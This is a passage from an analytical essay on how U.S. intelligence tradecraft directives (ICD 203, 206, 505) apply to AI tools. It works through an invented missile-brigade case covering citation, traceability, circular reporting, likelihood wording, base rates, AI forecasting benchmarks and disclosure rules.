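Suppose the finished text reads: "Seven launchers were on the road north of the garrison on 3 November. The brigade has probably deployed, though it may be on its annual exercise." The sourcing could look like this, with invented names and with "U" standing for unclassified:

- Endnote 1: (U) Imagery centre; image 4471; "Garrison and northern road"; 3 November 2026; information U; document U. Descriptor: clear daylight image. LaunchFind 4.1, set to mark objects scoring above 0.8, marked eight. An imagery specialist confirmed seven and identified the other as a fuel truck.
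- Endnote 2: (U) Human intelligence service; report 208; "Vehicles north of garrison"; 3 November 2026; information U; document U. Descriptor, from the report: the source saw the road directly and has reported accurately before.
- Endnotes 3 to 8: the six exercise reports, each in the same form as report 208.
- Source summary statement: The judgment rests mainly on one image and one eyewitness. Four other reports of movement repeat the eyewitness's account and add no independent support. Six reports describe an annual exercise. SumTool 2.3 summarised all 40 reports on 4 November and omitted the exercise. The analyst opened 15 reports and relied on the summary for the other 25.

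The exercise reports need full endnotes because the alternative in the text depends on them. The detector's details fit easily into the image's descriptor. The summarising model is harder to place because it is not attached to any single source.

An appended citation doesn't suit the model. ODNI allows one to note the use of an "analytic technique", but reserves these citations for information that doesn't support a specific part of the analysis, and the analyst relied on the model for 25 reports. ODNI also forbids using them merely to show how much research went into a product, so the analyst couldn't list the 25 unopened reports there for that purpose.

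ODNI encourages a source summary statement but does not require one. An agency could therefore meet ICD 206 with correct endnotes and never mention that a model had read most of the reports. ICD 203 supports disclosure because products "should" identify their methodologies, but an evaluator would have to know about the model to notice the omission. An agency could fix this by requiring the summary statement whenever an AI system has read something the analyst has not.

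### Tracing an output back to its inputs

An analyst can write citations like these only if the software tracks where its sentences came from. ICD 505 requires agencies to maintain data traceability between AI inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable". ODNI's rule that AI must let staff follow ICD 203 and ICD 206 matters when an agency buys a tool. If a summarising tool can't show which report each sentence came from, an analyst can't cite the most original source without redoing the work, so the tool doesn't meet the rule for that use.

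The detector's output is straightforward to trace because the software can store the image's identifier, the position of each object it marked, the score and the model version. A summarising tool can attach report numbers to each sentence, but for a sentence that blends ten reports, a list of ten numbers isn't enough to be useful. Tracing a claim from training back to a particular document is usually not practicable, so the directive's wording probably doesn't require it. ICD 505 separately requires agencies to track the provenance of AI, which is useful, but knowing who built a model doesn't show where it got the three-week figure.

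The directive's phrase "across AI inputs and AI-derived outputs" is broad enough to include tracing forwards from each report to whatever the model did with it, as well as backwards from a sentence to its source, which is what people usually mean by tracing. A forward log would have shown the analyst that six of the 40 reports contributed to no sentence in the summary, which backward links could not have done. Opening those six, at five minutes each, would have uncovered the exercise in half an hour. Forward tracing is probably the most useful thing an agency could ask a vendor to build.

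Classification gives analysts another reason to cite the original reports. If an AI system could plausibly reveal or recreate classified data it has been exposed to, ODNI requires its output to carry the highest classification and tightest controls found in that data, unless existing classification guidance supports a different marking. A sentence that such a system draws from a newspaper could therefore be marked top secret. Citing the newspaper shows readers where the unclassified information came from.

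Software could fill in much of an endnote automatically. The IC already has a machine-readable format for citations, described in ODNI's *Source Citations*. The latest public version is labeled May 2022, so it predates the AI fields by more than two years. Agencies may have a newer internal version. But until the format has fields for the prompt and model version, analysts will have to enter them as free text, which auditors can't easily search.

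### Checking whether the citations hold up

A model may cite a document that doesn't exist, or one that exists but doesn't support the sentence. In an agency's own tool, the first error should rarely go undetected, because software can compare each cited report number with the list of reports it gave the model. The second is harder to catch, because someone has to read the report. For example, a summary may cite a report for the claim that launchers were deploying when the informant reported only seeing them on the road.

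Researchers at Santa Clara University (2026) tested a related skill by measuring how well language models identify the sourced statements in news stories and the type, name and title of each source. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro (83.66%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (80.01%) reached the 80% accuracy that the researchers consider the minimum for practical use. All the models did well on names and titles, but the best score for "source justification", roughly the explanation of why a source is worth quoting, was only 56%.

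Newer models have since replaced the two leading ones and would probably score higher. The test also involved reading other people's sourcing, so it doesn't measure how often a model's own text contains invented or unsupported citations. The models' weakness in source justification is still relevant because source justification is close to what a source descriptor contains. A tool with this weakness might copy an informant's report number correctly but lose the reason to trust or doubt the informant.

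Intelligence staff are still working out how to test their AI tools. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* includes a research question from the Air Force's 55th Wing about how to verify that model-written summaries trace back to their sources. The question concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant documents and the model then writes from them. The Cipher Brief also lists the sourcing and validation of AI-assisted analysis among the practical tradecraft questions agencies now face.

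An agency could estimate its own tool's citation failure rate with fairly little work. It would draw citations at random from real summaries and have people who had not seen the summaries' conclusions decide whether each cited report supports its sentence. If 20 citations in a row pass, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%, because a tool that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 checks (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The agency would need about 300 passes without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 1%. It would have to repeat the test for each new version and type of task, and would need a separate test for omissions.

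For a single product, sampling is the wrong approach. The brigade assessment has eight endnotes, and the analyst can open all of them.

### One eyewitness, five documents

Accurate citations can still mislead if several documents repeat the same observation. In the brigade case, an eyewitness sees launchers and an officer files report 208. An agency repeats it in a daily digest, an allied service sends its own version of the digest back to Washington, a newspaper prints a leak, and an embassy cable quotes the newspaper. The database now holds five documents about launchers on the road. A model that summarises them may write, "Reporting consistently points to a deployment." Each cited document would mention the launchers, but all five would rest on one eyewitness's observation.

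The effect on a judgment can be very large. Suppose the analyst starts with a 25% chance that the brigade has deployed, or odds of 1 to 3, and that a report like this is three times as likely if the brigade has deployed as if it hasn't. One report triples the odds and brings the chance to 50%, a "roughly even chance" in ICD 203's vocabulary. Five independent reports would multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, giving odds of 81 to 1 and a chance of almost 99%, or "almost certain". If the other four documents only repeat the eyewitness, the chance stays at 50%.

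Language models can make circular reporting, a problem much older than AI, harder to spot. An analyst who reads the five documents may notice the same odd phrase or wrong road number in each. A model that paraphrases them removes those clues. Agencies can also create circular reporting by saving machine summaries alongside ordinary reports, because next week's search may return this week's summary as a sixth document. Checking with a second language model offers little protection, since both may have been trained on the same text.

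ICD 206 has good tools for this problem. If the analyst traced each account to its most original source, all five documents would lead to report 208. A source summary statement should also identify which sources are "meaningfully corroborative". Pangea Research's *Show Your Work* argues for these statements with the example of a product that cites 15 sources. Each source has its own descriptor, but the reader still can't tell whether they all draw on the same data. Pangea Research reports that ICS 206-01 goes further for public and commercial information. If a data provider is not the original source, the citation should include who created or owns the data, where it is hosted and any alterations to it.

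A summarising tool could help by grouping documents by who first observed the event and reporting "one eyewitness, five documents". To do this, it would need the links between reports, which the allied service may have removed to protect its sources. In that case, the analyst should describe the allied report as possibly derived from report 208 and not count it as separate support.

The satellite image corroborates the eyewitness's account because a camera and a person recorded the launchers independently. But it corroborates only that the launchers were on the road, which is consistent with either a deployment or an exercise.

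## How likelihood, analytic confidence and model scores differ

The language model's draft answers the question of whether the brigade has deployed with "probably", a word whose range ODNI sets in ICD 203.

### Seven bands and two sets of words

A product that expresses likelihood must take its terms from one of two sets:

| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
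| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable, improbably | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable, probably | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use one set of terms. A product that mixes them must carry a disclaimer that terms from the two sets express the same probability. If the brigade assessment uses "probably" in one sentence and "unlikely" in another, it needs that disclaimer.

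"Likely" covers probabilities from slightly above 50% to 80%, so two analysts can use the same word even when their estimates differ widely. Neighbouring bands share their endpoints, so exactly 80% is both "likely" and "very likely". No term covers chances below 1% or above 99%.

The directive is less clear on whether a product may print a percentage instead. Marchio (2014) wrote *If the Weatherman Can*, a history, while ODNI was revising the directive, and says the proposed text would allow numeric probabilities as an option. The final text requires "one of the following sets of terms" and prints the percentages as a third row of the table. An analyst could read that row as a third set or as a key to the other two.

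Other common words have no band in the table. One is "may", which the analyst in the brigade assessment uses for the possibility that the brigade is on its annual exercise. Marchio reproduces an explanatory box from National Intelligence Council estimates that kept the similar word "might" for events whose likelihood analysts could not assess. But this analyst has assessed the likelihood, at least roughly. If the chance of a deployment is at least 55%, the chance of an exercise is at most 45%, and the reader would learn more from a term for that range.

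### What confidence refers to

Likelihood is how probable an event is, while analytic confidence is how well founded the analyst's estimate is. Under ICD 203, analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on their understanding of the topic.

A product must not state a confidence level, such as "high confidence", in the same sentence as a likelihood. "We have moderate confidence that the brigade has probably deployed" breaks this rule, because a reader can't tell whether "moderate" weakens "probably" or describes something else. Splitting the statement into two sentences fixes the problem: "The brigade has probably deployed. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because one clear image and one reliable eyewitness support it."

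In a 2019 paper that ODNI (2024) later released under a freedom of information request, the National Intelligence University traces the rule to complaints from senior readers, who found confidence statements confusing. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, responded by telling the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state probability and confidence separately. ODNI extended the separation to the whole IC in 2015.

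The paper's main criticism is that ICD 203 never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies used the same three names (high, moderate or medium, and low) but disagreed about the criteria. All of them put source quality first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Most products seemed to default to "moderate", which gives a reader very little information.

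The National Intelligence Council's box defined three levels of confidence. High confidence generally meant that the information was of high quality or that the nature of the issue allowed a solid judgment. Moderate confidence meant that the information was credible and plausible, but not good enough or corroborated enough for high confidence. Low confidence meant that the information was questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that there were serious concerns about a source.

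The university's paper also argues that the two scales overlap, because the same factors feed both. Its example is an analyst who writes that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow but claims only low confidence. The paper calls this pairing nonsensical, and I agree in the case of an invasion, since weak evidence can't justify a probability of 95%. Low confidence makes more sense alongside a very low probability. With no reporting at all, an analyst could reasonably see almost no chance that a particular army will invade tomorrow, because armies rarely invade on any given day.

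The authors set out four options: improve the guidance, rebuild the concept, replace it or do nothing. The current directive still doesn't define the confidence levels.

### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency once tried using numbers to express likelihood. According to Marchio, senior Pentagon officials had complained for years about phrases such as "it is believed". Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, the agency's new director, wondered why analysts couldn't use percentages if weather forecasters did.

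In January 1976 the agency began a trial that gave judgments in selected products two ratings. A percentage showed the probability that the judgment was valid, and a letter showed the analyst's confidence in the source material (A for high, B for medium, C for low). The trial separated likelihood from something close to analytic confidence almost four decades before ICD 203 did.

The agency then asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of those liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. Because only 17% replied, the respondents may have been mostly people who already cared about the subject. In July the agency extended percentages to every major judgment in one of its main product lines and dropped the letters. The practice lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer in some form.

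Marchio has no definitive explanation for why it ended. The officials who had pushed for it left. A 1977 study based on 97 interviews with producers and readers of intelligence found that most were content with words like "probably". Some analysts feared that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. Don Mathis, who wrote some of the products, also blamed poor training and the failure to track how often judgments proved right.

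Without that tracking, nobody could know whether events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. Forecasters call this match calibration. The lack of a record matters as much for an AI system's number as it did for an analyst's in 1976.

### Numbers that look alike

The brigade case can produce five quantities that a hurried analyst might confuse:

| Quantity | Example | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
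| Likelihood | "probably" | The chance that the brigade has deployed |
| Analytic confidence | "moderate confidence" | How well sources, logic and knowledge support that estimate |
| Detector score | 0.93 | How strongly an object in an image matches what the detector learned to call a launcher |
| Token probability | 0.6 for the word "probably" | How strongly the language model favours that word as the next one |
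| Stated probability | "70%" | The estimate the language model wrote, given its prompt and the material it had |

The detector's score causes the most confusion because engineers often call it "confidence". An analyst who sees "confidence 0.93" beside a box on an image could easily write "high confidence", but the score doesn't reflect the other sources or the analyst's knowledge. It can be read as a likelihood only if someone has checked that about 93% of objects with that score are launchers. Even then, it gives only the chance that the object is a launcher, not the reason the launcher left its garrison, which could be an exercise.

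A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability, called a token probability. After "The brigade has", a model might give 0.6 to "probably" and 0.2 to "likely". These figures measure how likely each word is to come next in the sentence, and they would change if the analyst rephrased the prompt, even if nothing had happened at the garrison. If the analyst instead asks whether the brigade has deployed and allows only "yes" or "no", the probability of "yes" comes closer to a likelihood, but someone would still have to test it against real outcomes.

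A probability that the model writes out, such as "70%", is at least about the right event, but it may not be reliable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) summarises a review by Steyvers and Peters, which found that the confidence models put into words was less reliable than the confidence implied by their token probabilities, and more often too high. It also describes a study by Tanneru and colleagues in which models stated almost the maximum confidence whether their answers were right or wrong. That research covers models' confidence in their own answers, and most of the models were earlier ones. Recent forecasting contests give a much better picture of stated probabilities.

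To be useful to an analyst, the number must be calibrated and must also distinguish garrisons that are more likely to be empty from those that are less likely. If 2% of garrisons are empty on any given day, a program that assigns every garrison a 2% probability of being empty is perfectly calibrated but does not help an analyst find the brigade that has left.

### Turning a flag into a likelihood

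Suppose the detector's flag is the only new evidence, and no specialist has looked at the image yet. In tests, the detector flags 90% of sites whose brigade has deployed and falsely flags 5% of sites whose brigade has not.

It is tempting to conclude that a flag is right 95% of the time. But the 5% is a share of the sites with no deployment, and there may be a great many of those. The analyst also needs the base rate, which is the share of such sites that have deployed at any one time. Bayes' rule combines the three numbers. With a base rate of 2%:

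P(deployed | flag) = (0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 / 0.067 ≈ 0.27

The same sum is easier to see with 1,000 sites:

| Sites that have deployed | Correct flags | False alarms | Chance of deployment, given a flag | ICD 203 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 49 | 27% | unlikely |
| 100 (10%) | 90 | 45 | 67% | likely |
| 500 (50%) | 450 | 25 | 95% | very likely |

The detector is equally good in every row. The last row resembles a vendor's test set in which half the cases are deployments and half are quiet garrisons. The vendor could truthfully report that 95% of flags in that test were correct, but an analyst who applied that figure to ordinary garrisons would be wrong by almost 70 percentage points. A cited performance figure therefore needs a note on what the test set contained.

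The likelihood term is very sensitive to the base rate. A flag means "roughly even chance" only if the base rate is between about 4.3% and 6.4%. The correct term is "unlikely" or lower below that range, and "likely" or higher above it. Few analysts will know the share of brigades that have deployed to within two percentage points.

Analysts also have to choose which sites to count. On an ordinary day, 2% of all missile brigades might be deployed, while 10% might be deployed during a border crisis. Analysts make this choice using their knowledge of the country and the current situation, which the detector cannot provide.

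The false-alarm rate also needs care, because a 5% rate measured in spring won't hold in autumn if brigades go on exercise then. Suppose that 10% of brigades have deployed, that a fifth of the others are on exercise, and that the detector flags 90% of both groups. Of 1,000 sites, it correctly flags 90. It also flags 162 of the 180 that are on exercise and 36 of the 720 that are quiet. The chance of a deployment, given a flag, falls from 67% to 31%, which changes the estimate from "likely" to "unlikely".

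If the analyst has good records showing a base rate of 2%, and no exercise is under way, the analyst could write: "It is unlikely that the brigade has deployed, although an image detector flagged its garrison. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because tests of the detector at similar sites and records of past deployments support it." The first sentence might puzzle a reader because the flag seems to suggest that the brigade has deployed, so the product should explain that most flags at such sites are false alarms.

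If the analyst thinks the crisis has raised the base rate to 10%, the text could read: "The brigade has probably deployed. We have low confidence in this judgment because there is little data on how often such brigades deploy in a crisis. The judgment assumes that about one in ten has done so. If the true share is nearer 2%, a deployment is improbable." The product has to state the base rate because the judgment depends on it. The last sentence of the quoted text uses "improbable" because "unlikely" would mix the two sets of terms.

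An analyst who considers 2% and 10% equally plausible should use their average, 6%. The probability after a flag is then about 53%, a "roughly even chance".

The calculation also shows that a confidence level gives readers information that likelihood alone does not, despite the National Intelligence University's criticism. One analyst may reach 67% from years of deployment records and another from a guess at the base rate. Both should write "probably", but a single new report could move the second analyst's estimate much further. Analysts can warn readers of this by stating their confidence and the reasons for it.

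### How models use and read "probably"

A model can misstate a sound estimate when it turns the estimate into words. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, cite a survey in which people's median reading of "highly likely" was 90%. The early language models they tested struggled to match such readings until the researchers trained them further on the task.

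Current models do much better. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, to give each of 11 expressions of likelihood a number from 0 to 100. They compared the answers with a synthesis of 20 studies of how people read the same expressions. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

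The models gave most of the other words somewhat higher numbers than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at about 37%. People also disagree widely about that word, with some taking it to mean nearly no chance and others nearly even odds. A model summarising a report of a "possible deployment" could therefore make the deployment sound more likely, unless it keeps the original word.

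The gap was about two percentage points larger for "unlikely" and "improbable" than for "likely" and "probable", but the evidence for that difference is weak. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader does, the reader will take the risk to be lower than the model estimated.

The researchers also tested consistency in both directions by giving each model a number, asking for a word, and then asking in a separate query what number the word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average difference of 4.5 points from the original number. Llama 3 8B, a small model, was off by an average of 27.7 points, while a program that always answered 50 would have been off by only 25. This result matters for agencies that run small models on isolated networks.

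ICD 203's own vocabulary loses about as much information as GPT-5.5 did. Suppose a writer converts a number into the correct one of the seven terms, and the reader takes the middle of that term's band. The average error is then 4.6 points, assuming all numbers from 0 to 100 are equally common and the outer bands extend to 0 and 100. So for the best models, choosing the wrong word is probably a smaller danger than starting from the wrong number.

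The study used the words' everyday meanings and did not test ICD 203's table, which defines them differently. In the human studies, the average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85, whereas the midpoints of ICD 203's bands for those words add up to 100. The meanings have also shifted within the intelligence community. In 1964 the CIA's Sherman Kent proposed that "probable" should mean 75%, give or take 12 points, so his scale would call 85% "probable" where ICD 203 calls it "highly probable". A model trained on decades of text was presumably trained on examples of both usages.

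Asking a model to explain its number doesn't reliably help. Explanations usually made each model's answers more consistent, but the models then differed more from one another, and GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale.

An agency could avoid most of these problems by having the model give a number and software convert it to a term from ICD 203's table. The analyst would see both the number and the term, and could question the 70% before "probably" replaced it. Correcting how a model interprets such terms is harder. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Belem and colleagues in which models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the attached statement as true. The effect was much stronger than in people. If a model's assessment already favours a deployment, it might take an informant's "likely" as stronger support than the informant intended.

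### AI systems against strong forecasters

Until 2025, an analyst had good reason to ignore a model's forecast. In the second quarter of that year, Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compared a team of AI bots with a team of its professional forecasters. The bots scored −20.03 on a scale where zero means equal performance. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 shared questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The organisers hid the professionals' answers from the bots.

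*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot, down from nine in spring.

In September, Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that an AI system had also won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest between people and machines, for the first time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks that language models are now close to the best people on political questions, a year after writing that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so he has a stake in the answer, but the results support him.

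The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion from a different test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate from those.

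Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* calls the comparison fundamentally flawed. The company, which sells superforecasters' services, says language models have not matched them in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. It also objects that if an AI system anchors its forecasts to prediction markets, where people bet on events, those forecasts will move whenever the market does, even if the market overreacts to the news.

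*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the same benchmark, offers some support for that last point. It found that, after allowing for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters tested clearly beat the market price they had been given. Staying close to the price is a sensible way to forecast, and a system can score very well on such questions by doing so, but an analyst who already knows the price learns little from the result.

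The winning systems show that a probability an AI system writes out can be quite informative. Metaculus's own bots, for instance, must end their answers with a percentage, which the contest scores against the outcome. The older finding that models' stated confidence is nearly worthless no longer holds for forecasts from good systems.

It is harder to say how well this applies to a missile brigade. Typical spring questions asked how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file to go public. Such questions have clear answers within months, and plenty of public information is available on them. An army moving launchers may be trying to deceive observers, and the analyst might never learn whether the exercise was a cover.

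Intelligence readers also tend to ask what would happen if they took some action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions, and that experts still think the systems trail the top superforecasters. A system could be very good at estimating whether the brigade will deploy this month but much less reliable at estimating whether a US naval patrol would make it deploy.

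### Evidence, an alternative view or the judgment

Suppose a forecasting system with a strong record is given the 40 reports and estimates a 35% chance of a deployment, while the analyst estimates 67%. ICD 203 has no rule about AI forecasts, so the analyst has to use its general standards to decide where the 35% belongs.

Listing a model's forecast as evidence is usually a mistake, because the forecast is a conclusion drawn from reports that are already listed as evidence. Counting both would repeat the mistake of treating five documents from one eyewitness as five sources. In the example with a 10% base rate, counting a model's agreement with the detector as a second flag would raise the estimated chance of a deployment from 67% to 97%. If the forecasting system has found something the analyst hasn't seen, such as a local newspaper's notice about road closures for an exercise, the analyst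 should cite the newspaper.

The forecast doesn't quite fit the standard on alternatives either. ICD 203 describes alternatives as differing hypotheses, and the exercise is one such hypothesis. A lower probability for the same hypothesis isn't an alternative, though the reason for it may be. If the forecasting system took the six exercise reports into account, the exercise belongs in the analysis of alternatives whether or not the analyst cites the 35%.

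A large disagreement may still deserve a mention. ICD 203 says that significant differences in analytic judgment, "such as between two IC analytic elements", should be brought to customers' attention. An AI system is not an element of the IC, but "such as" introduces an example, so the standard could also cover other kinds of disagreement. Analysts must also consider contrary information and alternative perspectives, so ignoring the 35% because they disliked it would be hard to justify.

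The hardest case is when analysts use the forecast as their judgment. ICD 203 doesn't forbid this, and its accuracy standard even favours it. If the forecasting system has repeatedly done better than the analysts on similar questions, they would make the product worse by keeping their own estimate of 67% out of professional pride.

But ICD 203 requires more than a likelihood. The product must also explain the causes of uncertainty and support the judgment with information and coherent reasoning, so an analyst who pastes in "35%" without reasons meets at most the accuracy standard. If the product gives a confidence level, the directive bases that level partly on the analyst's own understanding of the topic, which a forecasting system can't provide.

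A sensible procedure is to write down an estimate, then run the forecasting system and look for the reason for any gap between the two. If the six exercise reports explain the gap, the analyst can lower the estimate, cite those reports and take responsibility for the result. The analyst then need not use the forecast as evidence. If no reason turns up, the system's past record is a reason to move some way towards its number, and the product should describe the system as a method and give that record. Without a record on similar questions, the analyst should give the unexplained number little weight.

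Agencies could build such records for both analysts and machines by logging each forecast with its date and checking it when the outcome becomes known. Collecting enough results would take time. If a perfectly calibrated system assigns a 70% probability to each of 100 separate events, usually between 61 and 79 of them will happen. With only 100 results, an agency could not tell that system from one whose 70% forecasts come true 65% of the time.

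## What readers are told about AI's part in a product

An analyst can use a forecasting system's track record to decide how far to trust it. The customer rarely sees that record and may not know that a machine had any part in the assessment. Citations only partly help, because they identify the evidence behind a claim without explaining how people and machines made the text, as a notice would.

The brigade assessment's eight endnotes could lead readers to the right image and reports even if the analyst had pasted in the language model's conclusion without thinking about it. A label reading "drafted with AI" would reveal the model's part but give readers no reason to believe that a launcher had moved. The AI fields in ICS 206-01 disclose some AI use, since they record a tool and its prompt, but an analyst fills them in only when citing what the tool produced.

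### The notice rule in ICD 505

ODNI's AI directive, ICD 505, requires that recipients be told when they receive "IC data produced or substantially influenced by IC AI". Its only example of how to tell them is a watermark, a mark embedded in a file or picture. The rule is a single sentence, and the directive doesn't define the terms that determine what it covers.

"IC data" could mean only records and files, such as the detector's log or a translated transcript, or it could also include finished assessments. The watermark example supports the narrow reading, because people usually watermark files, not conclusions. But the rule comes right after a sentence that makes staff accountable for their "analysis, decisions, and outcomes", which suggests that ODNI had analysis in mind. The narrow reading would also be odd in practice, because the analyst would learn that a machine had produced the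 detector's log, while the president, who is much further from the evidence, would learn nothing about the machine's part in the assessment. It is safer for an agency to assume that the rule covers assessments.

A "recipient" could be anyone from an analyst at another agency to an allied government. Information can lose its AI label when it changes form as it passes between them. An imagery agency might send an analyst a watermarked picture, and the analyst might then write "seven launchers were on the road", which carries no watermark. The customer still receives information that AI influenced, so the duty to inform should arise again, but the rule doesn't say who must do it. The imagery agency may think it has done its part, and the analyst may not realise there is anything left to do. The study in section 703 of the Senate's bill would examine how to keep AI labels attached as intelligence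 circulates.

The rule also covers only "IC AI". If an allied service sends Washington a report that its own language model wrote, ICD 505 doesn't require anyone to tell the American reader, and the analyst may not know either.

### How much influence is substantial?

"Substantially" qualifies "influenced" but not "produced". Read literally, the wording requires a notice on anything AI produces outright, however trivial. Cases in which AI influenced something a person produced are harder.

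The amount of text an AI changed is a nearly useless measure of its influence, though it would be easy to automate. A grammar tool may change every sentence of the brigade assessment without altering its meaning, while a model can settle the main judgment by supplying the word "probably". This measure would also count leaving out the six exercise reports as no influence.

It makes more sense to ask whether the product would have reached a different conclusion, or included something important, without the AI. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "influenced". Analysts often can't know what they would have written, but one who wrote down an estimate before opening the model's draft can at least compare the two.

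An agency could instead ask whether knowing about the AI would change how much weight a sensible reader gives the judgment. According to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026), Resnik and Hosseini have proposed a similar test for scientific papers, in which disclosure would depend on whether the use of AI was intentional, significant and relevant to evaluating the work.

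These last two tests can disagree. If the detector picks the garrison out of 10,000 images that nobody would otherwise have opened, and an imagery specialist then confirms seven launchers, the AI's influence is substantial because there would have been no assessment without it. Yet a reader can trust the specialist's count as much as if a person had found the picture. The directive's wording favours a notice here, and I can see a practical reason for one too, because the reader might want to ask about launchers that the detector missed at other garrisons.

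### When an agency may stay silent

An agency may omit the notice if "operational, sources and methods protection, or security considerations prevent notification". The word "prevent" makes this a strict test. If the brigade assessment leaked, a label could reveal that a program recognises this type of launcher, and the brigade might change its camouflage. That risk could justify leaving out the detector's name and performance, but it would be much harder to justify hiding that software had summarised the reports.

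The agency also has options between a full notice and none. It could put the details in a version for readers with a higher clearance, use a vaguer phrase such as "automated image search", or have the briefer explain in person. If any of these would work, security doesn't prevent notification, though it may limit what the notice can contain.

"Operational" is the loosest of the three grounds. A watch officer with ten minutes to issue a warning could argue that there was no time to write a notice, though a sentence prepared in advance would deal with most such cases.

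ICD 505 doesn't specify who may invoke an exception, and it doesn't require a record of the reason. Someone who later reads an assessment with no notice therefore can't tell whether an official carefully decided to omit it for security reasons or an analyst forgot it.

### The gap for free public tools

ICD 505's exemption for free public tools also applies to its notice rule. An analyst who pastes a free chatbot's answer into an assessment does not have to notify the reader, but the same answer from a paid version would fall under the directive. Whether the reader is told can therefore depend on the tool's price, which has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

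The 2024 *Interim Guidance on Foundation AI models issued by the Intelligence Community* draws a similar line, under which an agency acquires a model when it hosts or accesses the model differently from the public. This boundary is reasonable for many purposes, since an agency can't audit a chatbot it doesn't control. That reasoning doesn't apply to notices, because an analyst who takes a paragraph from a chatbot knows where it came from.

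The gap is smaller for classified work because analysts can't lawfully paste secret reports into a public chatbot, and the notice rule covers a public model that an agency hosts on a classified network.

An analyst who uses a free chatbot that their agency has banned is not acting "in accordance with applicable laws and policies", so the exemption doesn't apply. If the chatbot counts as "IC AI", which isn't certain, the analyst must give readers a notice, though few people in that position would do so.

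### The October 2024 rule on AI-only reports

On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), which aimed to speed up the government's use of powerful AI "with appropriate safeguards". Many of those safeguards were in a companion White House document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which listed forbidden and high-impact uses of AI in national security systems.

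One forbidden use of AI was to issue a report or assessment "based solely on AI outputs" without "sufficient warnings that enable the reader" to recognise that basis. Agencies could still issue such a report if they included the warnings.

The 2024 rule is narrower than the one in ICD 505 because it covers only work based "solely" on AI outputs, so one relevant fact from a human source could take a report outside it. It is also stricter, because the warning has to work, whereas ICD 505 only requires that someone inform the recipient. A watermark that only software can detect would not meet the 2024 rule, because it doesn't enable a reader to recognise anything.

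The word "solely" is hard to apply. If a model writes the whole brigade assessment from 40 reports by human officers, the agency could argue that the assessment is based on the reports and not on AI outputs. That argument is reasonable if someone has compared the text with the reports. If nobody has, the agency knows only what the model wrote about them, and the warning should apply. By the same logic, an assessment written entirely by an analyst would still need a warning if its only basis was a detector's log that nobody had checked.

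The framework also had a possible loophole. It banned using AI "with the intent or purpose" of doing the things on its list, so an agency that forgot the warning could argue that it never intended to mislead anyone.

The framework presumed that AI had a high impact when it was the "sole means of producing and disseminating finished intelligence analysis". Even if an agency warned readers, it had to test such a system in realistic conditions before using it, train operators on how the system fails, take steps against overreliance and ensure appropriate human consideration or oversight. These practices were supposed to improve the report before it reached readers.

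### Does the 2024 rule still apply?

The framework is almost certainly no longer presidential policy. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a replacement for NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The fact sheet announcing it mentioned only NSM-25, but the memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Although it doesn't name the framework, the framework's opening pages describe it as fulfilling a requirement of NSM-25, so it is hard to see what "associated guidance" could mean if it excluded the framework.

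The new memorandum removes the requirement for a warning on AI-only reports and contains no other rule about warning readers. Its accountability section holds commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to some of those protections.

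A replacement could still come. The memorandum gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget office 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a policy on AI in national security systems. No public sign of that policy had appeared by early December. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, which might cover the subject.

The U.S. Intelligence Community's *SI Ethics* page still listed the rescinded framework in late November, but the listing doesn't keep it in force.

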